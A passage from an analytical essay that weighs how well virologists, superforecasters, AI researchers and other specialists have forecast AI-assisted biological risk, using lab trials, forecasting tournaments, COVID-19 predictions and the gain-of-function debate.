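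Virologists seem to have erred mainly by overestimating novices. They expected four in ten complete beginners to succeed with AI's help and three in ten to succeed with the internet alone. They also overestimated AI, though less clearly. Their confidence in novices is odd, because the laboratory veterans whom Olvera interviewed stressed how much beginners lack. People who have done a task for years may believe that it takes practice and still underestimate how much practice they needed. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial's designers also overestimated novices, after consulting experts and running pilot tests. However, the designers underestimated novices at growing cells, which they had expected to be hard for people without a mentor.

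The trial doesn't show which group better predicted how much AI would help. Using a pooled model, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The ratio of the virologists' two medians is 1.33, almost exactly the central estimate, but the superforecasters' ratio of 2 is also within the interval. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what a typical member of the group believed. The superforecasters therefore scored better mostly because they expected few successes, with or without AI.

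Some forecasts that were too high for the AI group may only have been early, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the trial's transcripts. This doesn't excuse high forecasts for the internet-only group.

The survey did not include a group of AI researchers. The closest substitute is the planning assumption made by the trial's team, who specialise in testing what AI can do in biology. They assumed 40.4% for the AI group, which was about as far off as the virologists' 40%, and they expected AI to add 22 percentage points, compared with the virologists' 10. A planning assumption is not quite a forecast, and this one drew on advice from biologists, so it is weak evidence of how AI researchers would have done and gives no reason to think they would have done well.

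### What accuracy on the trial says about the larger risk

In his post for METR (2026), Righetti wrote that the trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He thinks the result shows that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests, but he also thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate what AI does outside them.

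The forecasters reacted mildly to the results. Before and after the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These counts don't support the institute's statement in its summary that most forecasters revised their estimates slightly downwards.

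Accuracy on the trial also had little to do with how worried people were. The 15 most accurate forecasters started with a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. That difference is tiny next to the spread of opinion, since the middle half of all forecasters ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Knowing who predicted the trial best is therefore almost no help in deciding which end of that range to believe.

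The same forecasters have now made predictions that a repeat of the trial could test. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate for novices using 2026 models and 11% for novices in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters had just been badly surprised, and they agreed closely on a number near the result they had been shown. That number may be too low if Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the newer models.

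### The tournament's first results

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, and climate technology. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. Among these groups, the most accurate scored 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, roughly the 57th percentile compared with the 50th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

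This parity is partly due to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so always predicting no change did at least as well as the typical participant. Such questions can identify someone who wrongly expects disaster every year, but they do little to show which of two sensible people forecasts better.

The groups did differ on the questions about AI. Both underestimated its progress, but superforecasters did so by much more. They had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on three written benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Domain experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, superforecasters gave 2.3% and domain experts gave 8.6%.

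The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would have missed all four, so together they probably provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than four.

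Superforecasters therefore did best on the laboratory trial and worst on AI benchmarks. They expected less of AI than the experts did both times. It turned out to be less useful than forecasters thought in a laboratory, and more capable than they thought on written tests. A general habit of expecting little from new technology would produce both results, without any special insight into biology or AI. (The habit also served them on climate technology, where everyone was too optimistic and the experts more so.)

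AI specialists might have forecast AI progress even better. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they generally expected AI to reach particular capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did. Progress was faster than nearly everyone expected, so earlier dates were usually more accurate. The tournament's biorisk experts included no declared virologist, so even a separate score for them would not show how well virologists forecast.

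These track records do not settle who is right about catastrophe. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) add in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Even a good short-range record may therefore provide no evidence about the long-range forecasts that set them apart. Specialists and superforecasters barely moved towards each other's views during four months of argument, despite incentives to persuade.

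### Disease experts and the public in April 2020

COVID-19 allowed a larger test, though of different experts. In Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter's *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public made four predictions about the end of 2020. Nearly all answered between April 7 and 16. For each prediction, they also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth.

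| By December 31, 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges containing the outcome | Public's ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

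All the outcomes except the number of deaths are themselves estimates. Experts were closer on every question, and numeracy alone did not explain their advantage. Laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test still put British deaths at only 25,000, and their estimate of the virus's lethality was about three times the experts'.

The experts were also overconfident. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain three of the four outcomes on average, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the numerate laypeople's contained 0.7. So an outsider in April 2020 would have done well to prefer the experts' forecasts to laypeople's, but to widen the experts' ranges considerably.

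Epidemic modellers had similar trouble. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of these specialists between February and May 2020. Recchia and colleagues examined the mid-March survey, in which 18 modellers predicted the number of reported American cases on March 29. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual count was 139,061, which exceeded the highest estimates given by 15 of the 18. They did better on deaths for the year. Their range was wide, at 195,000 to 1.2 million, but it contained the eventual total of 379,705.

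Experts sometimes overestimate too. Published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola epidemic tended to be too high, and only 37% of them came within 50% of the true number of deaths. In both records the forecast ranges were too narrow, and an outsider can widen them without knowing whether the next forecast will be too high or too low.

Practised amateurs are a tougher benchmark for experts than the public is. Recchia and colleagues note that users of the forecasting site Metaculus appear to have beaten disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But in early May 2020, when both groups predicted that year's American deaths from the disease, the modellers' median of 256,000 was closer than the Metaculus median of 197,000, though both were well short. Comparisons between people and computer models are also mixed. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews studies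 in which people tended to beat models at predicting COVID-19 cases but did worse than a combination of models at predicting deaths. Restricting the comparison to self-declared experts made no difference.

These records provide almost no evidence about virologists. Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and the 140 included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers and one virologist. How far a virus will spread through a country is also mainly a question for epidemiologists. The pandemic is evidence that people who know a subject forecast it better than people who don't, and that experts are overconfident about their own subject, but it doesn't show how accurate or overconfident virologists are.

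### Did the rationalists see it coming?

People who trust the AI safety community on epidemics often cite its record on COVID-19. They usually mean the record of the rationalists, a loose community interested in reasoning and probability whose main forum is LessWrong and whose membership overlaps heavily with AI safety. *On “armchair epidemiology”*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, urges readers in capital letters to ignore official pronouncements and listen to "contrarian, rationalist nerds" and technology tycoons on social media. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky among the people to follow and Elon Musk among the exceptions.

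The exception shows how hindsight distorts this kind of record. Once the pandemic had arrived, anyone could pick out the contrarians who had warned about it and leave out those who had played it down. A reader in January 2020 could not yet tell which contrarians would be right. To learn whether contrarians as a group were worth following, one would have to collect what all of them wrote beforehand, including those who were wrong.

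The LessWrong community's alarm about COVID also came later than its reputation suggests. Some members were worried and stocking up early, but posts on the site were still mostly cautious and ambivalent on February 25, the day San Francisco declared an emergency. Posters became really alarmed in the last days of February and the first week of March. By then Italy had begun locking down towns and American share prices had fallen about 7.5% from their mid-February level. Defenders reply that the community still moved faster than Western officials and most of the Western public. That may well be true, though some ordinary New Yorkers were clearing shops of surgical masks in late January. Defenders also point out that few of their friends caught the disease, but people who can work from home and take precautions may avoid infection without having predicted anything.

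The record must also include false alarms. Suppose a community warns about ten outbreaks in twenty years and one becomes a pandemic. If its members gave each outbreak a 10% chance of becoming serious, they were perfectly calibrated and their warnings were probably worth having. If they gave each one 80%, they were badly overconfident. They will remember the successful warning in either case, so without dated probabilities nobody can tell whether they were calibrated or overconfident.

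David Manheim, who had pushed for better pandemic forecasting for years, is one of the few people to have published their forecasting failures. In *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* he writes that he made few specific forecasts before mid-March 2020 and failed in several ways. One account can't establish how well his community did, but a few hundred like it, from people chosen in advance, would form a track record.

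### Why no one can score the main question

A quiet year is weak evidence about the risk of a large human-caused epidemic, and a short calculation shows how weak. Take the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, at 0.3% a year, and suppose that a more worried expert says 3%, ten times as high. If a year passes without such an epidemic, the first expert gave that outcome a probability of 0.997 and the second gave it 0.97. The evidence from the quiet year is the ratio of the two:

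0.997 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.028

Someone who thought the two experts equally likely to be right would now favour the calmer one by 1.028 to 1, which is 50.7% against 49.3%. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same amount. To reach 20 to 1, a common benchmark for strong evidence, takes n years, where 1.028ⁿ = 20. Using the unrounded ratio,

n = ln 20 ÷ ln(0.997 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 109 years.

Estimates that are closer together take even longer to tell apart. The same study's figure for a world in which AI matches a top virology team is 1.5%, and it would take about 247 quiet years to favour 0.3% over that figure by 20 to 1.

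An epidemic would be much more informative than its absence. It would multiply the odds in favour of the expert who said 3% by ten, and if that expert is right, one should occur after about 33 years on average. But waiting for 100,000 people to die is a terrible way to score a forecast. It also might not work, because people would have to agree that the epidemic was human-caused, and they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for a century, but the dispute is about whether AI is changing it.

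Nobody has a track record on the main question yet, and the years without a disaster since ChatGPT appeared are only weak evidence against those who are worried. For someone who began by thinking annual risks of 0.3% and 3% equally likely, four such years would shift the odds to about 1.12 to 1 in favor of the lower figure.

### Which half of the asymmetry claim has evidence

There is some evidence that biologists misjudge AI. Most of the experts in the 2025 study expected AI to match a top team of virologists years later than it did. But the superforecasters in that study also predicted too late a date, and domain experts of every kind in the tournament underestimated AI. AI specialists gave earlier dates, so they would probably predict AI better than virologists. Nobody has asked both groups the same questions at the same time, so the size of the gap is unknown.

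The virologists also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. The claim's supporters tend to assume the opposite error, that virologists underestimate AI because they don't take it seriously. An outsider who raised the virologists' estimates to correct for their ignorance of AI would have made their forecasts of the Active Site trial less accurate.

There is no evidence for the other half of the claim, that AI people are reasonably well calibrated on virology. Superforecasters did beat virologists on a question about laboratory work, which shows that outsiders can. But the institute selected superforecasters for their records of accurate prediction, and nobody selects AI researchers that way. The community's warnings about COVID-19 don't provide that evidence either, because most were not scored forecasts and they did not concern laboratory skill.

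The commenter on *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* may still be right, because the claim compares two gaps and only one has been observed, and only roughly. Anyone repeating the Active Site trial could easily measure the other by asking thirty AI safety researchers for their predictions before the trial starts. Until someone does, there is reason to give less weight to a virologist's estimate of when AI will reach some milestone, but no reason to give extra weight to an AI researcher's estimate of what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

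## Which specialists to ask

The forecasting studies grouped people as virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters. Those labels are too broad for someone deciding whom to ask, because one "biosecurity expert" may have spent twenty years studying the Soviet weapons programme while another drafts rules for DNA suppliers. It is better to start with the question and look for people who have learned part of the answer through their work.

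| Specialist | Knows from experience | Usually has no special knowledge of |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Whether an experiment with a virus would work, and how it goes wrong | Who wants to start an epidemic, or how fast AI will improve |
| Synthetic biologist | What people can design and build from genetic parts, and what software adds | How an infection would spread through a population |
| Epidemiologist | How far and how fast a disease would spread, and what slows it | How hard a pathogen is to make, or how likely a release is |
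| Historian of weapons programmes | Why states and groups tried, and what stopped them | Whether new tools remove the old obstacles |
| Intelligence analyst | What particular states and groups are attempting now | Whether the science would work |
| Biosecurity policy staff | Which safeguards exist, what they cost and what governments will accept | Whether an experiment would work |

Virologists specialize, and someone who has spent a career on plant viruses may never have done the kind of work in dispute. The Virology Capabilities Test gave each virologist questions only from that person's own specialties, and an outsider should be just as selective about whom to ask.

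Synthetic biologists are good people to ask what design software adds to a trained person's abilities, but they may be too relaxed about the dangers. *Experts' moral views on gene drive technologies* cites a study by Ndoh, Cummings and Kuzma in which natural scientists expected less harm to people and the environment from an example of synthetic biology than social scientists did. The natural scientists may have known more, or they may just have been more comfortable with the technology.

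Epidemiologists' knowledge matters most once a pathogen has infected someone, so they can judge how bad a release would be much better than how likely it is. Their views on policy may also rest on arguments that a reader can weigh without knowing any epidemiology. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, for example, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, an influential statement of research ethics, when they questioned the creation of new viruses that could cause a pandemic.

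Historians can explain why programmes with money and staff struggled. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds Soviet work on anthrax and smallpox to the cases in which written instructions were not enough. But much of the evidence comes from people who worked in the programmes. Franz and Alexanian interviewed biosecurity experts anonymously for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and ranks catastrophic pandemics among the world's most pressing problems. One interviewee complained that a book on the Soviet programme had relied on former weapons scientists, who would naturally exaggerate how special their skills were. The same expert pointed out that the Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon, which counts against the view that no state would want a contagious one.

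Intelligence analysts may know what a particular group is planning, which hardly any academics do, but they have had trouble with the science. Vogel's *Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments* (2013) examined how American analysts dealt with experiments on the H5N1 bird flu virus, and found that they lacked the resources to evaluate the work or navigate the politics around scientific advice. Her policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center adds that analysts had only occasional contact with science advisers and almost none with social scientists, who could have told them how hard it is to repeat an experiment in a different setting. According to The World's *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts* (2016), the intelligence agencies joined the discussion only after the government's biosecurity advisory board had issued its first recommendations. This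 evidence is about a decade old, and the agencies may have improved.

Policy staff know things about governments that virologists rarely learn. One of Franz and Alexanian's interviewees thought that people worried about catastrophic epidemics overestimate how readily governments will pay for defences against them. Even measures with everyday health benefits are hard to fund, and a warning system that nobody uses between disasters may fail in untested ways. But a policy analyst without laboratory training has to get the science from someone else. If that person is the virologist the outsider has already asked, the analyst's view of the science is not an independent second opinion.

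### The gain-of-function dispute

Specialists in the right field can still disagree. Biologists have argued since 2011 about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new property. Much of this research is harmless, but they disagree about work that might enable a virus to cause a pandemic. The argument began when two teams altered H5N1 so that it could spread between mammals. Researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012 and resumed it in 2013.

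In July 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, 18 people founded the Cambridge Working Group. They included epidemiologists, microbiologists, a Nobel laureate and scholars of law and ethics. The group wanted scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, responded that researchers could do this work safely and that extensive rules already covered it. It also argued that risks and benefits are difficult to compare accurately because the benefits of research are often unexpected and build up over time.

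Both groups accepted that accidents happen and that research can be useful. But the Cambridge group thought the experiments should wait until someone could reliably quantify the benefits, and Scientists for Science did not. Knowing more about viruses would narrow this disagreement only a little, because it is partly about which side should have to prove its case.

Opinions varied within both groups. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, signed both statements. In NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author who had also signed the Cambridge statement wrote that they saw important benefits in the research, worried about its safety, and above all supported both groups' call for discussion. Many people took the Cambridge statement as a demand for a moratorium, which neither writer had supported, so their signatures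 were a misleading guide to their opinions.

Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, matched the 378 signers of the two petitions with 19,257 of their publications. They then tested how well a scientist's research topics and past co-authors predicted which petition he or she had signed. Scientists who worked on virology or immunology were more likely to support the research, even after the team controlled for co-authors. Opponents came from a looser mix of fields, including public health and evolutionary genetics. Their research topics predicted very little once the team controlled for co-authors, but having worked with other opponents remained a strong predictor.

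Edelmann and colleagues suggest that the supporters drew on their familiarity with laboratory precautions, while the opponents were more influenced by colleagues. If so, the opponents' signatures represent fewer independent judgements than their number implies. But supporters who trained in the same field may all trust the same precautions for the same reasons, so their signatures may not be independent either. The study measured what people had published on but did not directly measure what they knew about safety, so it cannot separate knowledge from habit. It also covers only people who signed one of the two petitions, and most virologists presumably signed neither.

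The argument intensified again after COVID-19. In January 2023, 156 virologists published a statement, *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen et al., 2023), in three journals of the American Society for Microbiology. They defended gain-of-function methods as ordinary tools that had helped to produce vaccines and cancer treatments. They accepted that the risks of some experiments clearly outweigh the benefits, but said that such experiments were rare and already faced strict oversight. They wanted scientists with the relevant expertise to make the decisions under the supervision of Congress, rather than have legislators write the details into law. The signers included Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two of the 18 founders of the Cambridge group.

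In *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, the biologist Bahry (2023) replied that virologists had defended risky research by listing the benefits of safe research. None of the listed experiments that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Bahry did not need to be a virologist to make this objection, and readers can check it against the list. He agreed that the risky work has value as basic science, which sometimes has benefits nobody predicted, but he wanted researchers to defend it openly on those grounds.

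Bahry also objected to the virologists' claim that most of their field had been open-minded about the origin of COVID-19. He pointed to prominent scientists who, in early 2020, had dismissed the idea of a laboratory accident, some calling it a conspiracy theory. Both sides could be right, since a few dozen well-known people can shape a public debate while most of their colleagues stay undecided and silent.

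### What virologists have at stake

Someone whose grant pays for an experiment is not a neutral judge of whether to ban it. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reports that the 36 founders of Scientists for Science included the two researchers most prominently associated with gain-of-function work. But Edelmann and colleagues note that the vast majority of people on both sides of the dispute had no direct interest in such research.

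Virologists do have a broader interest in protecting their field. A month before the 2023 statement, four of its signers had published the editorial *Virology in Peril and the Greater Risk To Science* (2022), and in the statement the signers said they feared politicians would use hearings to discredit virologists. People who feel outsiders are attacking their profession may be slow to criticise it in public. National politics has probably made this worse. AEI's *Getting serious about improving biosafety* criticises the Trump administration for presenting the previous government's oversight rules as dangerous failures when they were imperfect and needed refining.

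Critics of the research have interests too. Biosecurity organisations need donors and governments to take the danger seriously, and a researcher who works on safer alternatives may gain if funders drop the risky experiments. An interest on either side is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not show that the claim is false.

It also matters which conclusion a specialist's interests favor. Virologists gain from reassuring people about laboratory accidents, but their interest is much less clear on AI. If people came to believe that AI makes dangerous viruses easy to produce, governments might restrict the data and tools that virologists use, but they might also spend more on vaccine research. A virologist who doubts that chatbots would help a terrorist is therefore not obviously protecting their own interests. When scientists call for limits on experiments in their own field,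 as some microbiologists did in 2014, their concern is more informative because self-interest cannot easily explain it.

### Two counts of the same people

Two experts in Olvera's first essay disagreed about how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated thousands or more, while Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. Olvera reports that they differed mainly over how difficult one technical step is and whether anyone would notice the work.

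Finding out why the two experts disagree is more useful to an outsider than averaging their counts. Suppose, for illustration, that the higher count is 5,500 and the lower one is 55. The average is about 2,800, which neither expert has any reason to believe. If each of the two disputed points accounts for a factor of ten, and the outsider finds that Sharkey was right about the technical step and Montague was right about detection, the outsider should settle on about 550.

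The two points also require different specialists. People who have done similar work can judge the technical step. Whether anyone would notice depends on how laboratories run, which a safety officer or building manager may know more about than a distinguished virologist. Readers could learn where the two experts disagreed without either of them publishing anything dangerous.

The reasons also affect what each count implies about AI. If a future model made the technical step easy for anyone with basic training, Sharkey's count would change little, because he already thinks many people can manage that step. Montague's would rise about tenfold on the illustrative figures. So Montague, who is more reassuring about the present, has more reason to worry about that advance, though someone who heard only the two totals would probably guess the opposite.

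We can't determine from history which count is right, because both are consistent with such attacks almost never happening. If one person in a million is a would-be mass killer, as assumed earlier, a group of 5,500 has about a 0.5% chance of containing even one, and a group of 55 has about a hundredth of that chance. This reasoning fails if skilled people are much more likely than others to have the motive.

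### Who speaks in public

Olvera argues that the people who understand biological risk best rarely write about it, because most of them work in laboratories, government agencies or national security. Advocacy and policy organisations write about it instead, and she thinks their incentives push them towards worst cases. Her argument is plausible, but it also suits her, since her interviewees were mostly reassuring. The only way to find out what the experts who rarely write think is to ask them, and those who agreed to talk to her were a selected group too.

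Some organisations openly coordinate what they say. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a "collective advocacy approach" in which AI developers, academics, biosecurity experts and officials present policymakers with a common vision of risk. It argues that policymakers can be more confident when different actors give them the same message. But if those actors agreed on the message beforehand, a policymaker should count it as one negotiated position. It may still be a good one, since people with different interests had to accept it.

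AI companies have interests that may affect what they say about biological risk. A company that warns about misuse may be sincere, but it may also benefit if the warning leads governments to restrict rivals that let anyone download their models. A company about to release a model has an incentive to play down the risk. Its staff often have test results that no outsider has seen, so their opinions can be well informed but hard to check. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI, and they recommend scepticism towards people who have a political or financial stake in the technology they are assessing.

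Secrecy makes this harder to sort out. Governments classify much of what they know about weapons programmes, and biosecurity specialists withhold some of the rest as "information hazards", meaning true information that could help someone do harm. One of Franz and Alexanian's interviewees thought that many public writings on biological weapons are wrong, partly because so much of the evidence is classified. Another thought that people worry far too much about information hazards, and that refusing to study a threat leaves defenders unable to understand it.

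Secrecy keeps outsiders from using one of Goldman's best methods, which is to watch whether experts answer each other's objections. An expert who says "I can't tell you why" may or may not have a good reason. It sometimes helps to ask which step the experts disagree about, without asking for details, as it did with the two counts.

Podcasts tend to invite AI people who have read a little virology, as the commenter who made the asymmetry claim complained, perhaps because such guests are easy to find and used to speaking in public. *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity* is by someone who entered the subject through a six-day course and admits tending to see it in terms of AI. The course taught that epidemics also depend on infrastructure, manufacturing and supply chains. Such a course is a sensible way to begin, but it does not qualify anyone to settle disputes between virologists.

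People who are expert in both AI and biology are hard to find. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews about AI, one expert estimated that only a small group worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours, or about two months of full-time work, on problems where the two fields meet. That group has surely grown since the interviews, which date from around 2023. Another interviewee, who had watched twenty years of predictions that some new technology would let anybody become a bioterrorist, said that technologists have long underestimated how hard biology is to misuse.

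### Anonymous interviews

The 80,000 Hours series is the closest thing to a record of what biosecurity specialists think in private. Franz and Alexanian spoke to more than a dozen people in government, foundations, universities and companies, all at least mid-career, and offered them anonymity so that they would speak candidly. They chose experts they considered trustworthy and established, some of them from the effective altruism community, so the group probably leaned towards people who take catastrophic epidemics seriously.

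The experts still disagreed sharply. One thought a determined individual or small group could make and use some biological weapons relatively easily, and doubted that tacit knowledge had been a great barrier even twenty or thirty years ago. Another thought people constantly underrate the obscure skills involved, and noted that even states had struggled. A third said the claim that ChatGPT would produce a generation of weapon makers "drives me berserk". This expert guessed that a chatbot might cut the time it takes to learn what the steps are from ten hours to one, but would not shorten the months or years of other work.

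80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* reports that the experts generally agreed that AI poses new risks but disagreed about how large and immediate they are, partly because they were thinking about different kinds of AI. One expert dismissed chatbots as no threat at all but wanted the American government to start improving the screening of DNA orders immediately, because AI design tools would make the current methods inadequate. This expert could have answered either yes or no if asked whether AI makes biology more dangerous. Another was most worried about chatbots, because they might tell people which questions to ask.

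Several interviewees criticised how their own field forms opinions. One said that some senior people are overconfident about which threats matter and that many others defer to them too readily. The same expert thought that biosecurity people in effective altruism had never seriously weighed the benefits of gain-of-function research and tended to start from their conclusion. Another said that an authority's confident claim can go unquestioned for years, and gave the example "nature is the worst bioterrorist". The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* relied on a version of that claim when they doubted that AI could help anyone design a worse pathogen. The claim may well be true, but their repeating it is not further evidence for it.

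One interviewee blamed rudeness for some of the lack of communication between biosecurity people and pathogen researchers. The expert said that people who worry about catastrophic epidemics talk about pathogen researchers in extremely negative terms, then complain that the researchers will not engage with them. When the expert approached researchers as collaborators, most were enthusiastic, and those who resisted usually saw a real harm in caution that biosecurity people had overlooked. If this is right, an outsider who relies on the AI safety community's account of what virologists think may be learning how virologists respond to hostile questions.

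Readers cannot look up an anonymous expert's record, training or employer, so they lose most of the evidence that would help them decide whom to believe. The anonymous interviews are a good source of arguments and of the range of opinion among people whom 80,000 Hours trusts. However, they don't show how many specialists hold each view, and their remarks about chatbots predate the models that outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions.

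### The certainty trough

The people closest to a technology are not always the best judges of it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) drew on studies of technologies such as missile guidance to argue that confidence does not simply rise with closeness. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they have seen the errors and awkward choices behind each result. People one step away, such as managers and users who are committed to the technology, are the least uncertain. People far away, or committed to a rival technology, are very uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the middle group sits in a trough.

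If the pattern holds here, an outsider should be wary of confident people who rely on virologists or AI researchers without doing the work themselves. These could include policy staff who quote a model's test scores and a laboratory director who has not run an experiment in years. The outsider would have reason to ask the person who ran the test or experiment what nearly went wrong.

There is little evidence that the certainty trough holds here. Scientists for Science declared themselves confident that research on dangerous pathogens could be safe. Their founders included the people closest to the most disputed experiments, whose confidence seems to contradict the trough, but people who sign a petition during a political fight may have doubts that they mention only to colleagues. Most of the other signers worked near gain-of-function research without doing it, so their confidence fits the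 trough quite well. The theory is difficult to test if it can explain both groups' confidence.

Surveys of AI researchers do not settle the question either. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey. They also cite a study by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists and 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits. The people closer to AI were more favourable towards it and also more often ambivalent. Neither comparison includes a group one step removed, such as executives or investors, so neither can show whether there is a trough between researchers and the public.

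Lahsen found a more basic problem when she studied climate modellers: it was hard to say who was a producer and who was a user, because several groups build different parts of a model and use each other's work. The modellers were also sometimes worse than users at spotting faults in their own models. Producers and users are at least as mixed in AI and biology. A virologist who writes test questions for a language model produces the test but only uses the model, and the reverse may be true of a company's safety researcher. An outsider who wants to know where a test or an experiment is weak should ask both someone who made it and someone who has relied on it.

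## Dividing the question between fields and combining the answers

An outsider who has found a good virologist, historian of weapons programmes and AI researcher still has to turn what they know into one estimate. It is often better to ask each expert only about their own field and calculate the overall probability of a human-caused epidemic from their answers, because an expert asked for the overall probability would be guessing about the other two fields.

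### Splitting the risk in two

The simplest version splits the future according to whether AI reaches some stated capability:

P(harm) = P(harm | capability) × P(capability) + P(harm | no capability) × P(no capability)

People who build and test models should supply P(capability), because it is a forecast only about AI. P(harm | no capability), where the vertical bar means "given", is the risk from laboratory accidents, state programmes and attackers who get no help from AI with that capability. Historians and other biosecurity specialists know most about this risk.

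P(harm | capability), the probability of harm if the AI capability exists, is harder to assign to a single field. A virologist can say what a beginner with AI help would manage at the bench, but someone else has to say how many beginners would want to try. Neither needs an opinion on when such AI will exist, because the question assumes that it does. A virologist who reasons well but knows few facts about AI can therefore still answer the virology part.

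In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026. Suppose one person held both views. If p is the probability this person gave to the capability, and b is the risk without it, then

0.3% = 1.5% × p + b × (1 − p).

Since b can't be negative, p can't be more than 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. Even 20% is too high, because it would leave no risk from accidents or from attackers without such a model. At p = 10%, b is about 0.17%. On those figures, the capability multiplies the risk by nine. People usually quote a factor of five, which is too low because the 0.3% already includes some chance that the capability would arrive.

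A low p fits what the respondents said about AI. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, shortly before o3 matched the top team, which most of them had thought was years away. The probability of that capability is now 100%, but the headline 0.3% still reflects their much lower estimate. Quoting 0.3% as the biologists' view of today's risk therefore mixes their judgement about biology with an outdated belief about AI. Someone who trusts the conditional estimate should set p to 1 and say 1.5%, and TIME did roughly that under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely".

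### Why the next panel still said 0.3%

Months after o3 had passed the test, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its later panel, the 77 people who predicted the Active Site results. If the earlier experts had correctly predicted their reaction, the new panel should have estimated about 1.5%. Its median was 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% after members saw the trial's results. This is more puzzling because the later question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate.

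The two panels had different members, and opinions vary so much that the medians could easily differ by a factor of two or three by chance. But the later panel's upper quartile was 1%, so about three quarters of its members gave 1% or less. That result would be unlikely to arise from the chance selection of members if the typical answer were really 1.5%.

Medians also don't have to obey the formula, even if every person's answers do. Here are three imaginary experts, each of them consistent:

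| | P(capability) | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Expert B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| Expert C | 60% | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Median | 60% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The medians for overall risk and for risk with the capability match the real survey's, yet the median probability of the capability is 60%, three times the 20% limit. So the limit holds for one person's estimates but not necessarily for a group's medians. This does little to explain the later panel, because when the capability arrives, each of these experts moves to the figure in the "risk with it" column, whose median is still 1.5%.

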